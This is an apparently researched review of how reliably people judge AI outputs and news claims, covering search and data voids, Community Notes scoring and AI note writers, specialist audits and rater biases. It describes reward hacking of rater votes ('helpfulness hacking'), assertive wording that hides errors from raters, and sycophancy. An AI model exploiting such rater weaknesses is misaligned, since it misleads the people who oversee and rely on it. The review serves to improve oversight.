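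In Study 1, researchers randomly assigned 3,006 Americans to two groups and encouraged only one to search online. Both groups judged whether articles less than 48 hours old were true. The encouragement raised the share of false articles that people called true by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of about a fifth.

In study 2, each person judged an article, searched, and judged it again. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading switched to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false or misleading". People who couldn't decide at first also moved to the wrong verdict more often than to the right one. Some participants might have changed their minds on a second reading even without searching, and this design can't separate that effect from the effect of the search. Studies 1 and 5 avoid this problem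 by comparing randomly assigned groups.

Study 3 repeated study 2 with new people three to six months after the articles were published, when fact-checks had had time to appear. The effect was still nearly as large, at 6.6 points. Study 4, in June 2020, used only articles about COVID-19, a subject with plenty of reliable coverage, and found an effect of 6.7 points. In study 5, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. The effect was larger, at 10.7 points, probably because the researchers could check that people had searched.

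In these results, the closest measure of confidence is a seven-point scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". Searching raised the average rating of false articles by 0.16 to 0.26 points in the first four studies, although the change in study 1 could be due to chance. These shifts are small, and we can't tell from them how many people became certain.

Disagreement among the professional fact-checkers, whose kappa was 0.42, weakens the result somewhat. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the false articles that would still have been rated false if one professional had changed their mind, searching still increased belief, but in two of the four studies they rechecked, the increase in "true" verdicts was no longer statistically significant. Dropping articles makes any effect harder to detect, so this doesn't refute the finding, but it leaves open the possibility that searching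 misleads people most on articles whose falsity is debatable.

### Data voids

Aslett and colleagues think the main cause is *data voids*, search terms for which a search engine has little reliable material. Fact-checkers never check most false stories and may take days to respond to the rest. Low-quality sites copy one another's stories and use distinctive phrases that reputable outlets avoid, so somebody who searches for one of those phrases finds several pages that seem to confirm the story.

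One article in study 5 claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Searches that included "famine" but not "engineered famine" returned no unreliable sites, while 63% of searches for "engineered famine" returned at least one.

In about 9% of searches, people pasted in the headline or web address of the article they were checking. When the article was false, 77% of these searches returned an unreliable site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. This was partly because the search found the article itself, but the gap remained large (57% against 18%) when the researchers excluded it. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to search this way.

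People whose results included at least 10% unreliable news sites were more likely to believe false articles than people who hadn't searched. Those who saw only very reliable sites were neither more nor less likely to believe false articles. The groups weren't randomised, and people who write better queries probably differ in other ways. Even so, the comparison suggests that avoiding data voids may prevent the harm without making people better at recognising a false story.

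Google told Scientific American, for the article *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation*, that its ranking systems emphasise quality and that it adds warnings to some results on fast-moving news. It also acknowledged that data voids are a continuing problem for every search provider.

### What searching did for true news

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, especially ones from low-quality sites. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often people rated each kind of article true.

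| Study | False or misleading articles | True articles, low-quality sites | True articles, mainstream sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +10.5 | +4.5 |
| 2. New articles, before and after searching | +7.1 | +8.1 | −2.4 (not significant) |
| 3. The same articles months later | +6.6 | +11.5 | no clear change |
| 4. COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +8.5 | no clear change |
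| 5. New articles, recorded searches | +10.7 | +23 | +9.1 |

Belief in mainstream articles had less room to rise, because 65% to 80% of people believed them without searching. Overall, searching seems to have made people more willing to call articles true, with only a limited effect on their ability to tell true from false.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the articles are false. In study 1, searching raised belief in all true articles by 7.2 points and in false ones by 5.7 points. If both effects count equally, searching helps when fewer than about 56% of the articles are false. In study 2, the increases were 2.1 and 7.1 points, which lowers the limit to about 23%. A developer whose model is usually right might therefore see raters' overall accuracy rise when they search, even as they approve more of the model's false answers, which the developer most needs them to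 catch.

### Telling raters to look things up

Resnick and colleagues found that raters did better in a version of the experiment that required them to search for evidence and paste in the best link before giving a verdict. It took between three and four of these raters to do as well as one journalist, compared with about eight raters who had done no research. A group of about 15 who had searched matched three journalists, which even 54 raters who hadn't searched could not do.

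The age of the articles can't fully explain the conflict with Aslett and colleagues, whose study 3 also used old articles. The teams' different measures of success probably explain more. Resnick's score is a correlation across all articles, true and false, so it wouldn't change if searching made every article seem more believable by the same amount. On Aslett's main measure, the same shift would count as harm. Resnick's searchers may also have been more careful, because only 28% of those who started the version with research passed the entry test, against 41% for the version without it. Having to choose the best evidence may also make people read more critically than being told to search.

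In a third version, raters reviewed links that earlier raters had found. They agreed with one another more than raters who searched for themselves did, but large groups of them predicted the journalists' judgments less accurately. About 14 of them were needed to match two journalists, compared with seven raters who searched independently. Resnick and colleagues suspect that using the same links led raters to make the same errors. This could also happen when an AI picks the evidence for every rater.

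Later work has concentrated on how people search. *Query Smarter, Trust Better* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 765 searches about misleading articles from Aslett's study 5. People who reached the right verdict had made more searches (1.82 on average, against 1.53) and used fewer words from the headline. Their search results also came from somewhat more reliable sites.

These habits are difficult to teach with a line of advice. Elsweiler and colleagues gave 200 new participants a misleading article and a search page, and most of them saw one of four tips on the page. The tips made no significant difference to the quality of the search results. Without a tip, 60% of people recognised the article as misleading, compared with 55% of those advised to use their own words and 51% of those advised to make several searches. Advice to read all the search results before writing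 a query looked more promising, at 78%, but with about 40 people in each group, that could be due to chance.

In *Seek and You Shall Find*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) asked 170 people medical questions, such as whether probiotics help treat eczema, and gave some of them a sidebar with search tips that appeared at suitable moments. People with the sidebar made 75% more searches and opened twice as many results, but they were no more accurate overall. They were right 73.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% for people without it. The sidebar seemed to help a little on harder questions and do slight harm on easy ones, where a second search can lead someone to abandon a correct answer.

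Amateurs can be taught *lateral reading*, the professional fact-checkers' practice of leaving an unfamiliar website to find out what others say about it. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* describes a school trial in which students who learned and practised this in class became significantly better at judging whether online content was credible. Short instruction had less effect in a 2026 trial with 2,666 adults in Germany, reported in *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*. The trial taught some people lateral reading and others how to search for a specific claim. Both groups became slightly better at telling reliable from unreliable information, though some of the gains could be chance, and after two weeks neither was distinguishably better than the control group. The trial also found no sign that teaching people to search backfired, which challenges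 Aslett and colleagues.

Searching is probably safer for checking AI answers than for checking viral news, because reliable sources cover most of what people ask and few web pages make errors such as naming Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania. The risk is higher for recent events, fringe health claims and unusually phrased answers, where a rater who pastes the model's sentence into a search box may find the pages that the mistake came from.

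For those subjects, developers would do better to have raters search for the question instead of the model's answer, submit a link, and work separately. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) suggests that requiring a link does little on its own to prevent wrong verdicts. Crowd workers checking politicians' statements tried to find reliable sources, mostly from the first page of results, but still agreed little with one another. Developers could also ask for a verdict both before and after the search, using answers already known to be false, and count how many correct rejections turned into approvals.

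## Community Notes, where volunteers' votes also train an AI

In the experiments on amateur fact-checking, participants judged articles that researchers had chosen. On X's Community Notes, volunteers decide which posts to correct and which corrections to vote on. The system began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, and Facebook, Instagram, Threads and TikTok have since adopted versions of it. The company that runs X now also uses the votes to train an AI that writes notes, so a mistake that many voters share can appear in a note under a post and also be trained into the AI.

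### How votes decide which notes appear

A contributor who thinks a post is misleading can write a short note with links to sources. Other contributors then rate the note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). With enough ratings, a note can earn the status Helpful or Not Helpful, and only Helpful notes appear publicly under the post. Most notes never earn either status. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that 87.9% of 30,791 health notes were stuck at "Needs More Ratings".

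If a simple majority decided, a note could succeed because more people from one political camp turned up to vote. X uses *matrix factorisation* to prevent this. The method starts from a large, mostly empty table of who rated what, and finds a few hidden numbers for each person and each note that roughly reproduce the ratings. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the formula as

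predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is how generous raters are overall, and i_u is how much more or less generous a particular rater is. The numbers f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The algorithm estimates them from past ratings alone, and in practice they mostly reflect the political left and right. What remains, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score. Under the basic rule, a note appears if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

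Suppose all raters are equally generous, so that μ + i_u = 0.2, and each has a viewpoint of either −1 (left) or +1 (right). Every left-leaning rater calls a certain note helpful and every right-leaning rater calls it not helpful. The formula fits these ratings exactly with i_n = 0.3 and f_n = −0.5, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the right. The fit is the same if 90 of 100 raters lean left, so the note stays hidden even though 90% of raters call it helpful. A note that 80% of each side finds helpful gets i_n = 0.6 and f_n = 0, so it appears. The real algorithm also pulls these numbers towards zero, and pulls i_n harder than the viewpoints. As a result, it attributes as much of the voting as it can to viewpoint, and notes with few ratings get low scores.

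Agreement across camps is evidence of accuracy because it filters out an important source of error, political bias. If left-leaning raters accept a false note because it embarrasses a politician on the right, right-leaning raters probably won't, and the disagreement shows up in the viewpoint numbers. But a mistake unrelated to politics stays in i_n. If both camps believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, a note "correcting" a post that names Harrisburg could score very well. No term in the formula measures truth, and a true note that one camp resents can fail.

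The algorithm also drops raters whose votes match the eventual outcome less than two thirds of the time. This removes careless people and some saboteurs, but it would also remove a specialist who kept voting against popular false notes.

### How accurate the notes are

The most reassuring evidence is a study of COVID-19 vaccine notes that researchers at the University of California San Diego published in the medical journal JAMA in 2024. Among 45,783 notes from December 2022 to December 2023, 657 were about COVID-19 vaccination (PatientEngagementHIT, *Community notes effectively targets medical misinformation on X*), and the team drew a random sample of 205 of these. The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist (CIDRAP, *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*), judged 97% of the sampled notes entirely accurate,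 2% partially accurate and 0.5% inaccurate (ASCP, *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds*, 2024).

This is fairly strong evidence for that subject and period because people with relevant expertise judged the notes directly. With a sample of 205, the true share of flawed notes could plausibly be from 1% to 6%. Extending the figure to politics or breaking news would be risky, because there is no large body of research like medicine's to settle the question.

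Wu and colleagues got a less favourable result. They checked 634 health notes that volunteers had voted Helpful, first for relevance (whether the sources contained something that would help a reader assess the post) and then for correctness (whether the note avoided distorting those sources). Of these, 68 failed on relevance and another 89 on correctness, so 75% passed both checks. Among 634 notes with Not Helpful status, only 44% passed both, so the votes did favour better-sourced notes.

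An AI model, GPT-4.1, made all of these judgments. Three graduate students reviewed 100 of its relevance decisions and 100 of its correctness decisions, and a majority accepted all of the former and 99 of the latter. This is weaker evidence than independent labels would be, because the students saw the model's verdict and reasoning and only judged whether they were acceptable. Two experts also reviewed the 89 notes that had failed on correctness and agreed on what had gone wrong, such as a claim that the source didn't support or a conclusion that went beyond it. Most of those failures were probably real, but the experts didn't review the notes that GPT-4.1 had passed.

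The model also received only one passage from each source, up to 512 tokens long (a few hundred words), which software had picked for its similarity to the post. A note could fail because its support was elsewhere on the page.

A note can also fail this audit and still be true. One Helpful note responded to a post claiming that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart conditions in 90% of vaccinated people. The note failed because it linked to a general page about heart disease that didn't mention COVID-19 vaccines, but it may still have been right to reject the claim. A note that accurately repeats an unreliable source would pass.

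The two studies' headline figures therefore conflict less than they seem to, because the JAMA reviewers judged whether vaccine notes were true, while GPT-4.1 judged whether health notes matched their links. Most of the vaccine notes that voters approve seem to be true, but many voters either don't open the links or don't mind what they find there. Wu and colleagues think that voters mistake fluent writing for accuracy. That is plausible, but they can't confirm it from their audit because they didn't compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same note.

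Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, provide a rough comparison that isn't limited to health. They collected 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify in January and February 2026. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of them and called 51.4% of those true. Fewer than 2% of the posts it called true, or under 200, displayed a note saying they were misleading. But only 968 posts in the whole sample displayed any note, so Grok and the voters may have contradicted each other fairly often where both took a position, and either could be wrong in those cases. In an earlier study that Wack and Warren cite, an older version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

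Contributors in their data also wrote 2,981 notes saying that a questioned post was accurate, but X's rules don't allow such notes to be shown to the public. Someone who knows that a disputed post is right can only tell the other raters and vote against notes that attack it.

### Biased raters and absent raters

Nobody knows which notes on X deserve to appear, so Truong and colleagues built a simulation in which they set each note's true helpfulness and bias. It had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, who cast about 1.8 million votes, spread across the notes as unevenly as on X. The researchers then ran X's open-source algorithm on the votes and compared the notes it chose with the ones it should have chosen.

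In an ideal version, where 2,000 unpolarised raters each voted on all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld 1.3% of the helpful notes. With realistic gaps in the voting, it withheld roughly 40%, even when the raters were honest and unpolarised. (The paper gives 30–40% in one place and over 40% in another.) When raters differed widely in how generous they were, it withheld more than 80%. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the notes it published should have stayed hidden.

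These error counts make the mildest case look worse than it was. The published notes in that case were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that should have appeared, so most of the mistakes probably involved notes that were nearly as helpful as the right ones.

Truong and colleagues also simulated raters who deliberately voted down helpful notes. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, none of the notes that the algorithm published were truly helpful. Raters who targeted only notes with a particular bias could block 90% of those notes while making up between 5% and 19% of all raters, depending on how polarised the raters were. Votes don't record motives, so honest people who were sure that a whole class of true notes was false could do the same damage. The simulation doesn't show how many such people vote on X.

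Real volunteers can also skip a note. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) tested whether volunteers avoid claims that are hard to check. They found 2,250 posts about COVID-19 vaccines for which volunteers had proposed notes between January 2024 and June 2025. They then asked 382 people in the United States, who saw the posts without the notes, to rate how hard each claim would be to check. Posts rated easiest had a 9.3% chance of getting a Helpful note, compared with 5.0% for those rated hardest.

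Contributors wrote just as many notes for the hard claims, but the leading note got about 6.5 fewer ratings for each extra point of difficulty on a five-point scale. Most of the missing ratings were "helpful" ones, and there was no sign of more "not helpful" ratings, so raters seem to have skipped these notes more than they objected to them. The hard claims were also more believable, averaging 2.8 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the easiest.

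Some people may have skipped notes on hard claims because those notes were weaker, rather than out of laziness. The notes cited slightly fewer sources, and raters more often judged them to be missing key points. The two participants who rated each post agreed very little about its difficulty. Such random disagreement usually makes a real difference look smaller and rarely creates a false one, so the true difference may be larger.

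A well-calibrated rater should skip a note they can't judge. But this leaves the decision to people who feel sure, and certainty is a poor guide to accuracy on misleading questions. Skipping also leaves relatively few successful notes about hard claims for a model to learn from.

### A model that learns from the votes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting AI models write notes alongside people, with only people voting. It also proposed training the models on those votes, which it calls *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. The method resembles RLHF, but the reward model would predict how several kinds of users would rate a note. Software would calculate the note's likely i_n from those predictions and use it as the reward. The writing model would then learn to produce notes that please people who usually disagree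 with each other.

In their proposal, Li and colleagues warn that if helpfulness votes don't perfectly match accuracy, a model could learn to write notes that are persuasive but false, which they call "helpfulness hacking". More capable models could also assemble respectable-looking evidence for nearly any claim, making the errors harder for raters to spot. They also warn that notes could converge on a bland, inoffensive style, that human writers could lose interest, and that AI notes could outnumber the people willing to rate them.

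X opened note writing to outside AI systems in September 2025. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically central raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, which averaged about 0.79. The advantage was smaller among right-leaning and strongly partisan raters. But only 13% of the AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing, because AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and late notes collect fewer ratings. All of these results are based on votes, so they don't show which notes were more accurate.

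The largest AI writer is X's own. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe this Community Writer, which they built at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok. Three of them had also worked on the 2025 proposal. The system works roughly as follows:

1. It collects posts that users have flagged or questioned, and a model predicts which of them could get a Helpful note. In the largest feed, about 17% of posts pass.
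2. Two versions of Grok search the web and write up to three drafts each, or decline if the post needs no note. One is a standard model. The other, CN Grok, has had further training on Community Notes data so that it writes notes people will find helpful.
3. Another model, trained on past votes and the reasons raters gave, picks each version's best draft.
4. Several filters reject weak drafts. One is a Grok model trained to predict whether a note will become Helpful. Another compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures.
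5. After publication, the system checks the votes every minute and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

X also limits how many notes each AI writer can publish a day. The limit depends mainly on the writer's *hit rate*, which is the number of Helpful notes minus the number of Not Helpful ones, divided by all the notes that count. A writer with 12 Helpful and 2 Not Helpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 10% and can publish 50 notes a day. With 22 Helpful notes, the rate would be 20% and the limit 500.

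Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful. Its notes received only 22% of the ratings, which suggests that the risk of overloading raters was manageable. Human writers were still contributing, since 30% of the posts with a Helpful note had no AI proposal.

Both versions of Grok read sources, and one filter checks screenshots of the linked pages to see whether they support what a note says about an image or video. But Miller and colleagues report only votes, views, speed and the number of ratings used, with no independent check of accuracy. The 97% figure they cite is for vaccine notes from 2022 and 2023, before X admitted any AI writer.

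Another experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closest to testing the accuracy of AI notes. They had OpenAI's o3 research and write new notes for the posts in their Helpful group. GPT-4.1, again the judge, rated 94% of these notes both relevant and correct, compared with 75% of the human notes. But o3 hadn't been trained to win votes on X, and no published study appears to have checked whether the Community Writer's notes are true. A good check would have experts judge a random sample, including notes the system deleted, without seeing the votes.

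Early mistakes can spread through deleted notes. If three volunteers wrongly reject a true note, the system may delete it and add it to the recent failures that the filter uses. The filter may then block a similar true note before volunteers can vote on it.

Language models can also predict the votes quite well without checking any facts. In *COMMUNITYNOTES*, Xing, Nakov and colleagues (2025) trained models on notes from about 105,000 posts, using only the text of the post and the note. The best models scored about 0.92 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken predictions of helpfulness. About two thirds of the posts had only Helpful notes, which makes the task easier, and accurate notes may well read differently from inaccurate ones. But a filter that uses only this text would probably miss a well-written note whose source does not support it.

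### When volunteers correct the AI's draft

Since February 2026, contributors have also been able to suggest changes to notes that Grok drafts. Grok can then write a new version, which goes back to the raters. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions up to early May, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. GPT-5.5 sorted the suggestions by type, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of two people on a test set of 100.

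About 40% of the suggestions disputed a claim, 21% were about whether the post needed a note, and 16% were requests for more context. Nearly half (48.8%) contained neither a link nor a checkable claim. Grok adopted 38% of the criticisms of sources but only 1% of the value judgments, and it was more likely to adopt suggestions with evidence. This offers some protection against volunteers who are sure of a correction but can't support it.

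The votes were less sensitive to evidence. Across 285 revisions, scores rose by about 0.085 more when Grok had adopted a suggestion that disputed a claim. Whether the suggestions contained anything checkable made no detectable difference. With so few revisions, a modest effect could have gone undetected, but a higher score is not enough to show that a note has become more accurate.

Final versions scored higher than first drafts on average, but only 41% of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so part of the gain could come from a change of raters. Some could also come from first drafts that scored low by chance. Only 1.8% of the collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The main obstacle seems to be a shortage of voters. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, and those raters were more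 experienced and more politically polarised than those who vote on ordinary notes.

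## How often people who rate AI answers are right

Community Notes produces many votes but very few known answers to check them against. Researchers can measure people's accuracy by hiding claims they have already checked among the ones people are judging. In a demanding recent test of this kind, specialists checking AI reports in their own fields misjudged about four in ten of the hidden claims.

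### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied *deep research reports*, long documents that an AI system writes after searching the literature. They recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each student wrote six research questions in an area where they had published as first author. Three AI systems wrote reports on the questions, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. Pay averaged about $30 an hour, and the students knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay.

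About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. To make a false claim, the researchers took a real sentence from a report and added an error of a kind they had seen AI systems make. They changed the frequency of antibiotic resistance genes from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300. In another sentence, they swapped the findings of two papers. In a third, they changed a student's "grit" from one of the factors behind better listening scores to the primary one. Making false claims this way saved a lot of work, because the researchers only had to confirm that their change had made the sentence false. For the true claims, they picked narrow statements with a citation, then used an AI model and a human reviewer to confirm that the source supported them. When the students later saw how the researchers had made the hidden tests, they agreed with 99.3% of the known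 answers.

Working alone, the students judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every claim without reading it would have scored 84%, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims in the final test set were altered. The researchers had aimed for four unsupported claims to every supported one.

That makes 60.8% a poor guide to the students' accuracy on ordinary work, but it doesn't make the students worse than useless. An expert who accepts 90% of true claims and catches 55% of false ones would score about 61% on the hidden claims. The same expert would score about 81% on the other claims in the test set, 27% of which were unsupported.

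The score is more useful as a measure of missed errors. The students misjudged 56 hidden claims, and at most 23 of those were true claims they rejected. So they accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 altered claims (28% to 47%). There were few students, since 15 reports at three per student implies only five. Each also judged more than 100 claims, and in a pilot the researchers had seen attention fade over long sessions.

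### How audits raised the score

Huang and colleagues then had the same students act as auditors of an AI checker's work:

1. The student labels every claim alone.
2. An AI checker searches the literature and gives its own verdict on each claim, with reasons.
3. Where the two disagree, the student compares the reasons and accepts the AI's verdict only if its evidence is stronger.
4. The accepted changes become the new labels, and a stronger checker starts the next round.

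After three audits (the paper counts the solo round as the first of four), accuracy had risen from 60.8% to 80.4%, then to about 86%, and finally to 90.9%. The students knew that either side could be wrong, but they didn't know how good each checker was. The first audit went like this:

| Student alone | AI checker | Share of hidden claims | Student right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45% | Always |
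| Right | Wrong | 16% | 83% of the time |
| Wrong | Right | 28% | 80% of the time |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | Never |

The AI checker was right on about 73% of these claims, so a student auditing it did better than either did alone. The students were also fairly good at resisting the checker when it was wrong, but they fixed none of the mistakes they shared with it, because there is usually nothing to audit when both give the same verdict. Huang and colleagues conclude that further progress depends on stronger checkers, which can find evidence that everyone missed.

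The experiment had no group of students who took a second look without an AI, so some of the gain may have come from having more time. But the three audits together took only about a third of the total expert time, because the number of claims needing attention fell from 621 at the start to 182 in the last round.

### Disputed labels in older datasets

If specialists miss this many errors, some of the expert labels that researchers treat as correct are probably wrong too. Huang and colleagues tested this on ExpertQA, a 2024 dataset in which specialists wrote questions and annotators judged each sentence of the AI-written answers. Their best-developed checker, DeepFact-Eval, disagreed with 90 of the 200 labels they sampled.

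Fourteen sentences made no checkable claim, such as a suggestion to narrow down the question, and were set aside. Specialists in the closest field then judged a random 30 of the remaining 76. They could use search engines and AI tools but saw neither the original label nor the checker's verdict. They agreed with the checker on 28 and with the original label on two. In one disputed case, ExpertQA marked as true a statement that an in-memory database "does not persist data on disk", although many such databases do save copies to disk.

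This is strong evidence against the disputed labels, but it gives no information about the labels the checker agreed with. ExpertQA also doesn't record why an annotator chose a label, so we can't tell whether they read the sentence more narrowly. The result was more even on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims with evidence for each label. The checker disagreed with 29 of 188 labels there. For 12 of those, the attached evidence didn't support the label. When experts compared both sides' reasons on the other 17, they couldn't decide on seven and sided with the checker on four of the remaining ten.

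An earlier study, *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), used much the same approach on crowd workers. Wei, Yang and colleagues built SAFE, an automated checker that splits an answer into separate facts and runs Google searches on each. On about 16,000 facts from AI-written biographies, SAFE's labels matched existing crowd labels 72% of the time. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. If those 100 were typical, the crowd workers were wrong and SAFE was right on about 21% of all the facts (0.28 × 0.76).

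It may be unfair to count some of those errors against the crowd workers, who judged the facts against Wikipedia while the researchers could search the whole web. The researchers had also built SAFE, the checker that did better. SAFE's advantage doesn't carry over to harder material. On the full set of test claims from deep research reports, Huang and colleagues found it right only 55.9% of the time, slightly worse than the score of about 59% it would have gotten by calling every claim supported.

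Other studies report figures between these extremes. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports that human annotators' scores matched domain experts' about 70% of the time and AI annotators' scores about 64%. In a Google DeepMind experiment on helping raters, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and an AI rater 87.7%. Averaging these figures or reading a trend into them would be a mistake, because each depends on how difficult the items were and how many were false.

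### How tone affects what raters catch

Raters may also miss an error because of how a model words it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to write some answers assertively and others cautiously, or to use complex or simple language. Crowd workers from Prolific then marked the errors in each answer and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers labelled a subset of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

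The table shows the share of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers found fewer errors than the researchers in every row, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. Even if every answer they marked was wrong, they caught at most about a tenth of the errors in assertive answers and a little over half in cautious ones. They also marked cautious answers as wrong more often than any others, although the researchers found the fewest errors there. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the cautious answers really contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

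The researchers' percentages are based on a small number of answers. They are consistent with 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and six in 48 cautious ones, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers also admit that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased. The general finding that crowd workers missed many factual errors seems more reliable, because it holds for all five kinds of answer.

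Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In a first experiment, Hosking and colleagues checked crowd workers' attention by sometimes pairing an answer with one that the same model had written for a different request. The workers gave the misplaced answer the lower score more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it as factually wrong more often, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Their overall impression of an answer seems to have influenced their judgment of its facts.

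The researchers took the most common verdict of about four raters, which probably also made the crowd look worse, because this method works badly for errors that most people overlook. Investigating any answer that even one rater flags may be a better way to find errors.

In the first experiment, a separate group of crowd workers scored the answers for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. In the experiment on tone, answers that seemed more assertive got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This could mean people reward an assertive tone, or that good answers tend to sound assertive.

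In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four datasets of preference labels for phrases that express doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and phrases that stress certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". Raters were slightly biased against doubtful phrases, which appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. But emphatic phrases were also more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters slightly preferred a plain statement to an emphatic one.

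These differences are small, and one of the four datasets is synthetic, so people may not have made all of the choices. Zhou and colleagues also had no known answers for these texts, so penalising doubt may sometimes have been right. They separately asked nine language models multiple-choice questions. The models were right on 53% of the answers they phrased emphatically and 32% of those they phrased doubtfully. A rater who couldn't check the answers but treated "I'm not sure" as a bad sign would have done fairly well on those questions.

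The two studies suggest that raters distrust answers that express doubt and tend to accept answers that don't. They don't support the stronger claim that raters prefer emphatic answers. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues helps explain why a plain statement is enough. They showed 25 people the opening words of an AI's answers to obscure questions about capital cities, and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. People chose to rely on answers with plain openings about 90% of the time, as often as on those with emphatic openings, and to look up about 90% of the answers that opened with doubt. A false answer can therefore seem certain to readers just because it is stated without any doubt.

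In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, which means agreeing with a person's stated or implied belief even when it is false. They had people choose between a convincingly written answer that endorsed a common misconception and one that corrected it. People usually preferred the correct answer, but they chose the sycophantic one a non-negligible share of the time.

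The study covered non-experts working without help, so it is a poor guide to what a specialist with a search engine would choose. People who preferred the sycophantic answer also didn't necessarily believe it, since some may have liked its tone, but their preference labels favour the false answer either way.

### Why agreement is a poor test of accuracy

Developers rarely have known answers for everything they ask people to rate, so they often report how well raters agree instead of how often they are right. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowd workers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers describe as good. The workers probably agreed largely because most of them marked most answers as free of errors, including many that weren't.

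Raters can also disagree widely without anyone making a factual mistake. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, using a written description of each score.

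The researchers measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 if scores differ only because the answers do, and close to 0 if the scores contain almost no information about the answers. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. It was 0.20 for correctness, the quality closest to factual accuracy, and lowest for how clearly the AI had stated its own limits. On the latter, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while another gave 170 answers a 4, including 163 that the first had given a 2.

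In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said they gave a high score only if the AI reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied with answers that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both standards are reasonable, and no answer key could settle which is right. If Jafari and colleagues had recruited three psychiatrists with the stricter standard, agreement would have been much higher, but nobody would have learned more about whether the answers were safe.

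The statistic somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. The psychiatrists' scores were typically only about half a point from their shared average. When most answers are of similar quality, even small differences in raters' standards can outweigh the real differences between answers. But disagreement was larger on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes would matter most, than on attention disorders.

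Agreement can mislead in a third way, when the second annotator defers to the first. This often happened in Huang and colleagues' pilot study when they asked a second annotator from a slightly different specialty to check a claim. The second label then added little evidence that the first was correct.

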